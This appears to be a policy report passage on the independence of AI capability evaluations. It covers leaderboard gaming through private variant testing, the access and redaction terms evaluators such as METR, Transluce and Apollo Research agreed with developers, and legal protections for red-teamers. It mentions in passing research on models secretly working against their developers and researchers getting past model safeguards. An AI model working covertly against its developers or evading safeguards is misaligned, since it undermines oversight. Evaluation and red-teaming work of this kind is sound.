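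### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and then decide which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined about 2 million votes on 243 models, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring variant will score about 20 points above its true level. Errors of this size are realistic. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069.

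"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers can train on this data, and in one experiment, adding it to a model's training raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena had also stopped showing voters 205 of 243 models without announcing it.

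The Arena's operator replied that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use such tests. It said that a released model's score was eventually based on new votes, and that ArenaHard was a different test with an AI judge. It also said that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use.

Fresh votes remove the 20 points of luck in the example, but a developer still gains by testing many variants that really differ and choosing the one voters like best. A developer that tries 27 variants will tend to find a more popular one than a developer that tries two, so a rising line may be partly due to developers trying more variants. Cohere staff co-wrote the paper, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, but most of the reply disputes how much the practices mattered rather than whether they happened.

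Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, to the Arena, where it reached second place. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena added it. The Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and the Arena changed its own policy. A series should score the version that the public gets and state how many private attempts its developer had.

### Forms of access

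Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. Other forms of access require an agreement, and developers usually attach conditions.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What the developer usually asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can get from the model | Payment and compliance with the terms of use |
| Early access | What a model can do before its release | Confidentiality, at least until the release |
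| Safeguards off | What a model could do if nothing blocked it | Tight security and a small group of testers |
| Internal information | How training, internal use and unreleased models are developing | Redaction rights, and sometimes approval of the text or the staff |

For a review of Anthropic's first pilot risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Developers may also share raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

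Usage credits, which a developer can stop at any time, give it some influence even without conditions.

### What testers have agreed to

METR's terms have changed a lot in a year, and other testers have negotiated their own. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the conditions for its six weeks of work inside OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

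| Agreement | What the developer controls | What the tester may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approval of the text by OpenAI's communications and legal staff | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Redaction of its own non-public information, and the right to leave silently | Which redactions mattered, in METR's judgment |
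| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Which requests to grant, and redaction of non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Choice of staff, access, redactions and all results on internal-only models | What OpenAI declined, and how the limits affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, and confirmation of what employees said | How redactions and refused confirmations limited the conclusions |

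A right of approval is the most damaging condition, because a company can use it to block a bad result. METR at least disclosed this condition in a note on independence at the start of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report.

The four-company pilot gave no company this right. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that a participant could have withdrawn for any reason before approving the use of its information. The report names four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew.

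METR also acknowledged informal pressures. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding such comparisons may be reasonable for a first look inside four developers, but it would defeat the purpose of a public series, which exists to compare models. An operator should therefore base its series on access that no developer can make conditional on the result, and publish findings from private access separately.

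Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. If OpenAI's strongest models are internal, Transluce's public findings will cover only weaker ones.

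In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### Redactions at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the clearest case of a tester that decided its own conclusions but did not control what evidence it had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks.

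The main measurement was how Anthropic's models scored over time on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see for its broader judgment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

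METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Anthropic said it wanted the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

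The terms still allowed METR to correct the company's public account. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

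In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A tester who has seen the hidden text can also judge the redactions. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined all five redactions and concluded that revealing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It also suggested a more accurate label for one of them. Such a review is reassuring when the redactions are few and minor, but it can't replace the evidence when a company has removed most of what matters.

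When results are used to track a trend, the contract could list a few facts that the developer may delay but never remove, such as the date of each model, its score and the test settings. Competitors could learn from an old score for an unreleased model that an advance happened, but little about how to repeat it. After six months, or once the model is public, the developer would have only a weak commercial reason to hide the score.

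### Money and personal ties

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

Funding rules that cover only cash leave out the value of free tokens. If developers provided all the tokens for the hypothetical long-task series costed earlier, they would cover two thirds of the operator's costs, yet the operator could truthfully say that it took no money from them. Under a better rule, the operator would count credits at list price, publish the total for each developer, and cap any one developer's share of cash and credits combined.

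Personal ties are harder to limit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

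The objection is strong where readers have to trust METR's judgment, as in the Anthropic study, but much weaker for the time horizon chart, because anyone can download the data and recalculate the result. Publishing data therefore gives some protection against conflicts of interest that no funding rule would cover.

### Choosing and guarding the tests

For the US school assessment NAEP, a governing board decides which subjects to test and what the tests should cover, and a separate federal statistics agency runs them. An AI series could have a similar board with no members from the developers whose models are tested. Developers could still report faulty questions, as OpenAI did with the SWE-bench tests, but they wouldn't decide what replaced them.

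Held-out questions need protection from outsiders as well as from developers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

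Running a private test sends the questions to the company that hosts the model. An operator needs a written agreement that the host won't store the questions or train on them, and should log every run so it knows which developers could have seen which questions. It can also keep the answers and scoring software on its own computers. With FrontierMath's first held-out set, for example, OpenAI could see the problems but not the solutions.

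### Deciding which models to test

An operator that picks models case by case may favour developers that offer early access or free tokens. A rule fixed in advance makes such favouritism visible. For example, the operator could commit to testing every developer's most capable public model within 60 days of release and listing any it missed, with the reason.

Evaluators can also test models at times other than release. The UK AI Security Institute suggested in an early post that testers should also retest a model after a major update, such as access to web search, or when outsiders find a new way to improve its performance. METR designed its four-company pilot to repeat at regular intervals instead of following public releases, so that it could cover models companies use only internally. A public series could test new models on release and publish the results on fixed dates.

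### Changes, corrections and bad news

METR's time horizon page shows results from both version 1.0 and version 1.1, so readers can check whether a change in the trend line came from new models or a new method. METR also announced a mistake in its curve fitting and showed how far each estimate moved. If an operator replaced old numbers without notice, people would keep quoting figures it no longer believed.

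Operators also need to commit to publishing results their partners won't like. METR did this in May 2026 when it wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). At the time, METR was still seeking access to Anthropic's models and data. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that lacked detail.

A promise to publish is easier to enforce when it includes a date. UK official statistics come out on dates announced beforehand, so a missing release is obvious. AISI has not announced a date for the second edition of its trends report, so readers can't tell whether it is late, cancelled or not due yet.

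### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers can find an operator's honest mistakes only if they can test the same models. Longpre and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' terms of use can deter this work. Researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards may lose their accounts or face legal action.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Developers would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies approve them or by offering an independent appeal. One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Approval by a trusted body partly addresses this, but could exclude researchers without an institution.

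US copyright law adds another risk because it restricts bypassing digital access controls. In October 2024, federal officials declined to create an exemption for research on bias and other harmful output in generative AI. A public series could reduce this risk by negotiating access for itself and for people who want to replicate its results.

### Bodies that set standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of testing organisations whose shared donors Bak-Coleman criticised, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This could make it easier for readers to compare the terms of different assessments, which each tester now describes in its own way.

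AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on auditing standards but doesn't carry out audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance, which would let readers see how thoroughly a claim had been checked. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

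Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries. A developer states a specific safety claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute it. This gives each assessment a clear question, but if two developers make different claims, their results can't be compared directly.

All three approaches concern the conditions of an assessment more than the continuity of a series. They would help readers judge whether METR had enough freedom at Anthropic, but not whether two versions of a benchmark are comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's work inside Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

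These standards are also voluntary, and some of the people who write them work for the organisations that follow them. Financial auditing has the same difficulty, but regulators there can punish a firm that breaks the rules.

### What the law requires

Four sets of laws come closest to requiring public measurement of AI capabilities, but none requires both the same tests across developers and published results.

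| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, and incident reports | A common test |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | A common test |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Scores comparable between developers |
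| EU AI Act | Evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, and incident reports | Publication of comparable results |

The dates and duties for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Under California's law, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before they release a new frontier model and say how much outside evaluators were involved. One developer can comply by reporting a time horizon and another by reporting the result of a biology test. The law also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could lower the cost of testing open-weight models if the state funds it.

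Audits alone don't make models from different companies comparable. Suppose one company's framework sets a limit of 50% on one cyber test, and another's sets a limit of 70% on a different test. An auditor could confirm that both models scored below their limits without knowing which was better at hacking.

The EU has the strongest legal basis for a common series. As Vishwarupe and colleagues note, Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols". The AI Office can also demand access for its own evaluations, which check compliance and investigate risks, but it does not have to repeat the same tests each year or publish the scores.

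In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer can meet that pledge with a private assessment that is unlike any other company's.

Lawmakers could close much of the gap without writing the tests into law. They could require large developers to give one designated operator access to each new model on equal terms, with developers having no right to approve the results. They could also pay the operator to publish on fixed dates. Existing laws identify the developers, and most require some kind of report, but they don't provide a shared test or the money to keep running it.
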